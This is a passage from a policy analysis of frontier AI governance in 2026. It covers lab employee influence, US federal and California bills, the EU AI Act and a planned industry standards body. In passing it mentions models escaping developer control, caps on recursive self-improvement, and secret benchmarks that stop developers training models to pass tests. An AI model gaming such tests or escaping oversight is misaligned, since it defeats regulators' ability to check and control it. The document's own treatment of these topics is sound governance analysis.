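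Staff have had more success influencing OpenAI's politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

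OpenAI told Curi that its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies say that executives were also adapting to a public backlash and had come to think some regulation was inevitable. Employees may therefore have hastened a change that was coming anyway, which would still matter. Their freedom to speak out is also limited. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company cited a breach of trust, but the firings may also discourage colleagues from speaking to journalists.

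The oldest of these victories, and still the clearest one for a principle, is the pledge against weapons work that Google's staff won in 2018. It lasted nearly seven years, and no protest since has made a lab give up so much business for so long.

### How growth thins out a norm

A norm depends on the people who uphold it, and rapid hiring can make them a minority even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 200 employees who all believe that an unexplained test result is a good enough reason to delay a launch. It grows to 5,000 by hiring 4,800 people, of whom 20 per cent agree. If nobody leaves, 1,160 employees share the norm (the original 200 plus 960 newcomers), or 23 per cent of the company.

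Nearly six times as many employees share the norm as before, so a plan like Shlegeris's, which needs only ten people, has become easier to staff. But small groups make the decisions about launches. When the company had 200 staff, everyone at every meeting shared the norm. Now, if five employees chosen at random have to decide, there is a 27 per cent chance that none of them shares it, and a less than 10 per cent chance that most of them do.

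Recruitment and daily life at the company can change this result a great deal, in either direction.

| What happens as the lab grows from 200 to 5,000 | Employees who share the norm | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of recruits already share it | 1,160 | 23% |
| Recruiters look for it, and 50 per cent of recruits share it | 2,600 | 52% |
| Worried people stop applying, and 10 per cent of recruits share it | 680 | 14% |
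| 20 per cent of recruits share it, and a quarter of the others adopt it at work | 2,120 | 42% |
| 20 per cent of recruits share it, but half of all who do later give it up | 580 | 12% |

Labs and applicants both influence who ends up working there. A lab may look for people who share its fears, or avoid them because they complain. Every successful appeal not to work at the labs removes some of the people most likely to hold the norm from the applicant pool. The Brookings essay urges employees to resist hiring only "true believers" in the company, who might be less critical of it.

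Socialisation, in which newcomers learn how colleagues behave, depends on how fast the company grows. If staff double in a year and nobody leaves, a newcomer with a question is as likely to ask another newcomer as a longer-serving colleague. At Anthropic's average rate of growth since its founding, roughly 70 per cent of staff would have under a year's tenure. Slower growth gives longer-serving employees a better chance to pass on their habits.

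Resignations also reduce the number of believers. If 300 of the 1,160 believers in the example leave in protest, and the lab replaces them with ordinary recruits, the share falls from 23 to 18 per cent. Each departure removes four-fifths of a supporter on average, since the replacement has a one-in-five chance of sharing the norm. That loss is real, but it is small if the warning persuades a legislature to act, or if the people who stay had given up on changing anything.

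The calculation gives every employee equal weight, but employees in any company differ in influence. One founder who shares the norm can protect it better than hundreds of junior staff, and if Marks is right that senior people worry most, the percentages overstate the effect of dilution. The calculation also counts everyone who believes in the norm, but the norm is only useful if people act on it. Coxon's colleagues, for example, apparently shared his fears but kept working.

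### Making staff influence permanent

Employees have influence mostly because they are hard to replace. The Brookings essay quotes an estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to build a leading model, and Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that departures also interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. But the researchers who make models more capable are the hardest to replace, so they have the most power. Safety researchers have much less bargaining power unless those colleagues threaten to leave too.

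mhdempsey expects even this power to fade soon. As AI takes over more research, a threat to resign will frighten a lab less, and once its shares trade publicly, executives will have investors to satisfy every day. He gave safety advocates about twelve months, starting early in 2026. Anthropic's decision to delay a model eleven days after its shares began trading suggests that a flotation does not end such choices at once. The point about automation is harder to answer, because the labs are trying to build systems that would make their own researchers less necessary.

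If that power is going to shrink, employees would do well to exchange some of it now for lasting rights. The Brookings essay suggests that they elect a board representative, or form something like the works councils that advise executives in other countries. Either could insist that the company consult the people its products affect, or follow certain technical procedures. Employees at several companies could also agree on shared practices. The author argues that sharing power with workers need not slow a company down, and can make it more competitive.

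A council would make it easier to object. Now, a worried employee has to find allies, risk a manager's anger and hope for attention from the press. A council with a right to see test results before a launch could raise the same concern as part of its ordinary work, even in years when nobody outside was interested. Executives would find that right harder to take away than a policy they had written, especially if it were in a contract or the company's charter.

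It would still represent the company's current employees, whatever they want. In the example above, 77 per cent of the voters do not share the founders' norm. An elected director at OpenAI in November 2023 would almost certainly have voted to bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees may be able to use their votes to help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. People who want a council to protect safety would therefore need to give it specific duties while enough of the staff still support that. These duties could include publishing its objections to a launch or passing them to an outside evaluator.

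## Which regulators and laws are still being formed?

A works council or a safety policy gives people only the rights that a company's leaders have agreed to. Legislators can grant similar rights, such as seeing test results before a launch, without the company's consent, and its executives cannot revoke them. At the US federal level, almost everything about such a law is still undecided. California and the European Union already have laws in force but have left many details to officials.

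### What a founding statute usually fixes

When legislators create a regulator, they usually settle which companies and dangers it covers, the threshold at which its rules apply, its budget, who appoints its head, what it may inspect, and whether it can stop a product. Officials can work out details later, but they generally have to go back to the legislature for a wider remit or a new power. By then the companies have organised their business around the old rules and will defend them.

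Thresholds go out of date fastest. Legislators often define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to be ready to change what the threshold measures as well as the threshold's value.

A weak choice on one feature can also undo a strong choice on another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework in which a federal agency must test every frontier model before release. The agency could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if the agency missed its deadline. The test would matter only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every lab. A later Congress could make the test meaningless by cutting the agency's budget, without amending the law.

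### How a federal bill reversed itself in six months

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override several states' laws on frontier developers.

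Preemption drew opposition from both sides. Roll Call (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that they took only seven weeks to turn a 269-page draft into a bill. They also changed the text in that time. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits.

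Trahan outlined another version on 19 November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would treat recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk and set a federal minimum that states could exceed. That minimum was the opposite of the feature Obernolte had most wanted, and the change took less than six months.

Comments from small policy groups probably affected the July text. The November change also followed a summer of incidents with AI agents and an election that Democrats won, so nobody can say how much of that change was due to those groups. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. A bill written by one party is easier to improve but may be harder to pass.

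### Three bills, one regulator

Two proposals stronger than Trahan's followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

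| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system | Safety standards set by the government |
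| How the government can stop a release | By blocking a dangerous model | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need | By order of the Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the most access. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it sold them. METR's staff have similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic allows it. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from actions their models took unintentionally.

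Earlier versions of Trahan's bill show how much can depend on the details of drafting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the rules, the incident reports and the licensing of verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, without the Senate vote that presidential appointees at that level usually need. The post could therefore be filled in days, but an unsympathetic Secretary could choose somebody who did not believe in the job. The June draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which would have included every leading American lab but exempted a small company with a dangerous model.

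None of these texts is close to becoming law. The July bill is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the present Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers and choose the committee chairs, but they will need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

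An outsider with a good idea therefore has several chances to influence the law. Beyer said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the sponsors were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders. After January, Congress will hold hearings and committee sessions where members can amend a bill line by line. If a bill passes, outsiders can also comment on the regulator's detailed rules. American law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three such rules, including the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework and the licensing of verifiers.

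Those 180 days might be more useful to a small group than the months before a vote, because far fewer people read a proposed rule on licensing verifiers than a bill in the news. But the companies' lawyers will certainly read the proposed rule.

### An agency without a statute

The obvious home for a federal regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models that developers submit voluntarily and publishes guidance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in 2025 by renaming and redirecting the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. No statute established it, so a later Secretary could change its name and purpose just as easily.

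The June draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 13 hours. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and could decline to do so in any year. Because CAISI's influence would depend on having enough engineers, each year's budget would also shape the agency.

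Trump's executive order of 2 June shows how quickly the executive branch can settle a founding feature when it does not need Congress. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access before a developer gave the model to other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and feared losing America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Twelve days later he signed a version with 30 days.

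That is a large change to a founding rule in less than two weeks, and it went most of the way towards what the industry had asked for. BGR's account does not establish that the lobbying caused the change, since Trump had his own reasons. But there was no public procedure for anyone else to argue for 90.

The signed order also forbids anyone to interpret early access as a licence or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Yet Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system in effect formalises the administration's current approach. If they are right, officials already have more influence over releases than the order formally gives them, but that influence can disappear when those officials leave.

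### Deadlines from the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. For now the accord is, in Trump's phrase, "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

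The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, oversees it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, with three vice chairs from elsewhere in the government. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for labs to report hacks, breaches and other problems early. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

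In early December the six companies agreed to dates for their pledges. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

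A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the deadline may change more at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The terms of these first contracts deserve more attention than the date because they will determine what an auditor may see, who receives the report and whether the company can end the arrangement. Legislators who later want to codify the accord are likely to start from what the companies are already doing.

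The task force is a little like the labs. Four officials can change its direction in an afternoon, but the public has no right to comment and cannot appeal to a court. Outside experts may find it easiest to influence the task force through the report on AI risk that it has commissioned from the President's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

The scope of federal AI policy depends partly on one adviser. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Trump told agencies to use the new term and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If Congress or an agency copies that definition into a binding rule, it could determine which companies the rule covers.

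### The bill that Anthropic wrote

The companies can also use an opening in Washington, and they can afford more lobbyists. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the story.

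Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the opinion of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it would not have to consider the harm of allowing the release.

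Evaluators would register with the department but certify themselves, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The most useful objection in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) is that the bill is too rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would override the main state laws on frontier AI. Anyone who wanted stronger rules would have to get another act through Congress. Such a bill would close the formative window as soon as it passed. Hashim also found improvements over the July FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on security and the risks of automated research.

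Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had given it some reason to want a judge to check the executive branch's power over it. A Commerce Secretary free to block models could use that power to punish a company. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks this fear outweighed Anthropic's concern about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Both dangers are real, but a law could guard against punishing companies this way by giving them a quick appeal after a block, without requiring the government to win in court before it acts.

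Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism within three days of the leak, saying that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Critics had much less trouble getting this promise than they have had getting Anthropic to slow down, perhaps because it is so easy to promise to redraft a bill.

### What California left to its officials

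California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who warn about such risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's current revenue, but no official can block a model's release.

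Much of the law's effect still depends on how officials apply it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that California must decide at the start of implementation which companies the policies should cover, how much detail a published framework should contain, and how to sort incident reports so that urgent ones get attention. They expect these decisions to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

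The second choice is a formative decision that few people will notice. Suppose a lab publishes a framework saying that it tests for biological risks "where appropriate". If the state accepts the phrase in the first year, other labs' lawyers will copy it, and an official who objects in the fourth year will have to explain why the rule has changed. If the state instead asks in the first year which tests the lab runs and what result would stop a launch, that level of detail becomes the norm.

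SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year and recommend changes, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would have to make any changes. Still, anyone who thinks the threshold of 10^26 operations is out of date can make the case at each annual review, without waiting for a scandal to prompt one.

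A much larger revision may come sooner. On 18 November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for mandatory safety standards, independent monitors in the labs, emergency shutdown orders and the authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement. The next day, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect. Hashim and colleagues think the states offer the best chance of fast, decisive action because Congress and the White House are hard to rely on.

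The proposals came about 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53 and would add the two powers it most conspicuously lacks, access and blocking. This is evidence that a weak first law doesn't necessarily prevent a stronger one. The first law may have helped, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks and California now has an office that receives incident reports. But the new powers are only recommendations so far, and the companies have most of 2027 to argue over definitions. An ordinary California bill passed next year would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to make it urgent.

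### The European rules with teeth

The European Union has gone furthest in turning promises into enforceable duties. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission created an AI Office within its own civil service to supervise these models. The commissioners control the office's budget and senior appointments, so it lacks the independence of a central bank or a court.

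Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules through this office. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. These powers are much greater than California's, and the Commission does not need new legislation to use them.

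The text of the Act is now hard to change without the consent of both the European Parliament and the member states. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. This threshold is easier to change than the text, because the Commission can do so itself unless the Parliament or the member states object. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which gives experts a formal way to start an inquiry.

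Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it obeys the Act. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models and tells developers how to assess and reduce severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

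The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on three drafts between the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 and publication on 10 July 2025. Anyone with relevant expertise could apply to take part. But model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and a company with a full-time policy team could answer each draft in far more detail than a volunteer at a small charity.

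The code is easier to revise than the Act, and the AI Office plans to review it at least every two years. People who missed the first round will get another chance by the summer of 2027. The AI Office's early enforcement decisions may matter as much as the next draft. If the office asks for access to a model only after something has gone wrong, companies will come to treat routine requests for access as extraordinary.

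### Does a delay reopen a law?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They got part of what they asked for. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties it postponed were due to begin.

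Those duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems such as job-ranking software, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a delay of a year. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change, so the frontier labs gained much less than companies that sell or use high-risk systems.

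A postponement weakens a law even if its wording stays the same. People who would have had protection in 2026 have to wait, and a company that prepared early has spent money that its slower rivals have saved. The bigger loss may come from doubt about whether the law will take effect on the new date. Suppose a duty would last ten years once it began. A 16-month delay removes 16 months of protection. If the delay also creates a 13 per cent chance that lawmakers will cancel the duty before it starts, the expected loss from cancellation is about another 16 months, roughly doubling the total.

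Delaying a law can also give people who want it stronger a chance to change it, but only if lawmakers have to vote on the text. The Omnibus needed a vote, and legislators used it to add a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people. If the Commission had been able to move the dates on its own, legislators would have had nothing to amend.

The two sides did not benefit equally from this opening. Industry got the main change it wanted, at least for high-risk systems. The new ban dealt with a different problem and does not make up for 16 months without rules on hiring software. Companies also learned from the amendment that the Union will change the Act less than two years after it became law if enough of them complain before a deadline.

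### Twenty-three authors and nine months

Counting the people who do the work gives a rough comparison of how open a rule and a lab are. The California report that first outlined the approach behind SB 53 had 23 authors. Newsom requested it in September 2024, and the group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. Even if all 23 had worked full-time for nine months, which they did not, they would have done 207 months of work. Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees do that much in less than one working day. Under the same generous assumption, the 13 chairs of the European code would have done about 120 months of work, which Anthropic's employees do in half a day.

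By this measure, one more capable person could make a much larger difference to a rule than to a lab. A twenty-fourth author would have enlarged the California group by about 4 per cent, while a new employee enlarges Anthropic by 0.02 per cent.

But this comparison is too favorable to the regulators. Most of those 5,000 people do not write safety policy, and just four people make up a majority of Anthropic's board. Legislators also rewrote the California group's ideas before they became law, and a thousand participants commented on the European code. It would be fairer to compare the people who draft a rule with the handful of employees who draft a lab's scaling policy, and those two groups might be about the same size.

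The bigger difference is who can get a hearing. The California group published its draft with a feedback form, and its final report summarises the criticism it received and the resulting changes. A stranger with a good argument could affect the text without knowing anyone who wrote it. Frontier labs sometimes ask outsiders to comment on a safety policy, but they choose whom to ask and do not have to explain why they ignored a comment.

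Several of the same people worked on AI policy in both California and Europe. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel helped to write the California report and were vice-chairs for the European code. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who also helped to lead the European work, reviewed the California draft. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, helped to write the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. A small group of experts can spread a good idea from one jurisdiction to the next in months, but it can spread a mistake just as quickly. Newcomers may also find the process less open than its rules suggest.

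Members of that circle also move to the organisations they write about. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped to write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Both can tell their new employers where the state's rules are still vague. Michael Chen, who also helped to write the Carnegie report, moved to a state agency instead, the California Office of Emergency Services, which has to decide how to respond when a lab reports an incident.

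## Which standards bodies are still being set up, and who is shaping them?

When legislators require labs to test their models for dangerous abilities, they often leave it to technical standards to specify which tests count and what result is bad enough to stop a launch. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a new body to write standards for frontier AI. Older European and international committees have been writing AI standards for years, and much of their work is unfinished.

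### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

Technical standards are voluntary until someone with power makes following them a condition of something else. The European Union does this by law. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the European Commission requests it and later cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company can meet them another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

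A government can get a similar effect by buying only from suppliers that meet a standard, and insurers can do so by refusing to cover companies that don't. In 1894 fire insurers in Chicago began paying for a laboratory to test electrical equipment, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances.

Contracts can work just as well. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council to maintain a security standard for card data. Shops follow it mainly because their banks require it, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. The card companies could impose the standard because they controlled card payments, which every shop needed. A frontier lab needs chips, cloud computing and large customers, so its suppliers and customers could impose a safety standard on it in the same way.

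Whoever writes the first draft of a standard has an advantage, because everyone else then comments on that draft. Critics can often get a sentence changed, but will find it much harder to change the list of topics or the definitions that later clauses rely on. The standard then becomes harder to replace as companies train staff in it and auditors build businesses on checking compliance. For example, ISO/IEC 27001, the leading international standard for information security, descends from a British standard first published in 1995.

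### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without the government

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under a public regulator. The AI industry would provide most of the funding. Any model that scored highly enough on the body's benchmarks would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released it openly.

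Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would consult the labs when developing its first tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

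Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also described the administration's treatment of Anthropic as a wake-up call. In June an export-control order had frozen the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. The labs therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to want predictable rules.

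The proposal was popular in the industry. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a federal agency with the power, from the agency's first day, to block a release.

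For a while the government seemed likely to take part. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. That plan stalled, and accounts differ on why. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. A Chinese report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), gives more weight to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Both explanations could be true, since two chief executives with access to the president could have weakened support among his staff.

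According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. They were already talking by then, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the discussions to before Amodei's call for coordination on 12 September, again citing unnamed people. OpenAI confirmed publicly on 15 September that the three were working on a body modelled on FINRA, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

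Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. Ten weeks earlier, the proposal had included a public regulator to back the group. The companies had tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### What the companies have and have not settled

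OpenAI has confirmed the project and its model. Almost everything else known about SAFA, including everything in this table, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information.

| | Reported plan | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors | Whether SAFA will test models itself |
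| Membership | Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face assessment in the first round | Who may join, and how capable a model must be to count as frontier |
| Enforcement | No powers described | Whether SAFA could punish or expel a member |
| Leadership | A working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and science adviser | Who will take the posts |
| Launch | By the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | The date |

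The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for the Commerce Department, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and would like SAFA to add further tests. If SAFA does, a lab might be able to choose which body's result to publicise.

The first chief executive will hire the first staff and probably approve the first benchmarks, so that appointment could have a lasting effect. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June. 李 lists others under discussion for senior posts, including Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Some of the people on the list had not been formally approached.

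The candidates for science adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject extremely well, but each has a conflict of interest. SAFA is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a lab, and METR already assesses two of SAFA's three founders. The charter could bar advisers from decisions about their own organisations, but so few people have the relevant skills that SAFA might have to exclude advisers constantly.

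On 20 October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as still creating a national self-governing structure. The White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary, is moving faster, with its signatories due to hire external auditors by 31 December. If SAFA opens in 2027, the labs will have chosen their auditors before SAFA has decided what an auditor should know, which will make it awkward for SAFA to rule that its founders chose badly.

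There is also reason to doubt that a new organisation will change much. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 with similar aims. 李 cites someone involved in the Forum's work who thinks companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body in response to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and settles disputes, and member fees fund it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its power comes from the law. Congress gave brokers' associations a legal role in 1938, and almost every firm that sells securities to the public now has to belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally can't keep selling securities to the public. The SEC approves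 most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

SAFA would have none of this at the start. A lab that left could keep selling its models and would risk only its reputation. The government could not just put the new body under the SEC either, because the SEC's powers concern securities, and Congress would probably have to extend them.

Even with the law behind it, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG, a consultancy that advises lawyers in securities cases. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labeled none, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. It is surprising that FINRA restricted none, even though SLCG may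 have set a low bar because its clients include people who sue brokers.

FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public than industry governors on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that this can fail through "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Hassabis's independent majority would face the same problem, particularly if experts expected to work for a lab after leaving the board.

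American courts have also shielded securities self-regulators such as FINRA from parts of competition law because the SEC oversees them. If three leading AI companies agreed to slow down with no regulator involved, a court might treat that as an illegal agreement to restrict output. So when the government dropped out, SAFA lost legal cover for the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal, as well as a way to make labs obey.

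### How Three Mile Island changed the utilities

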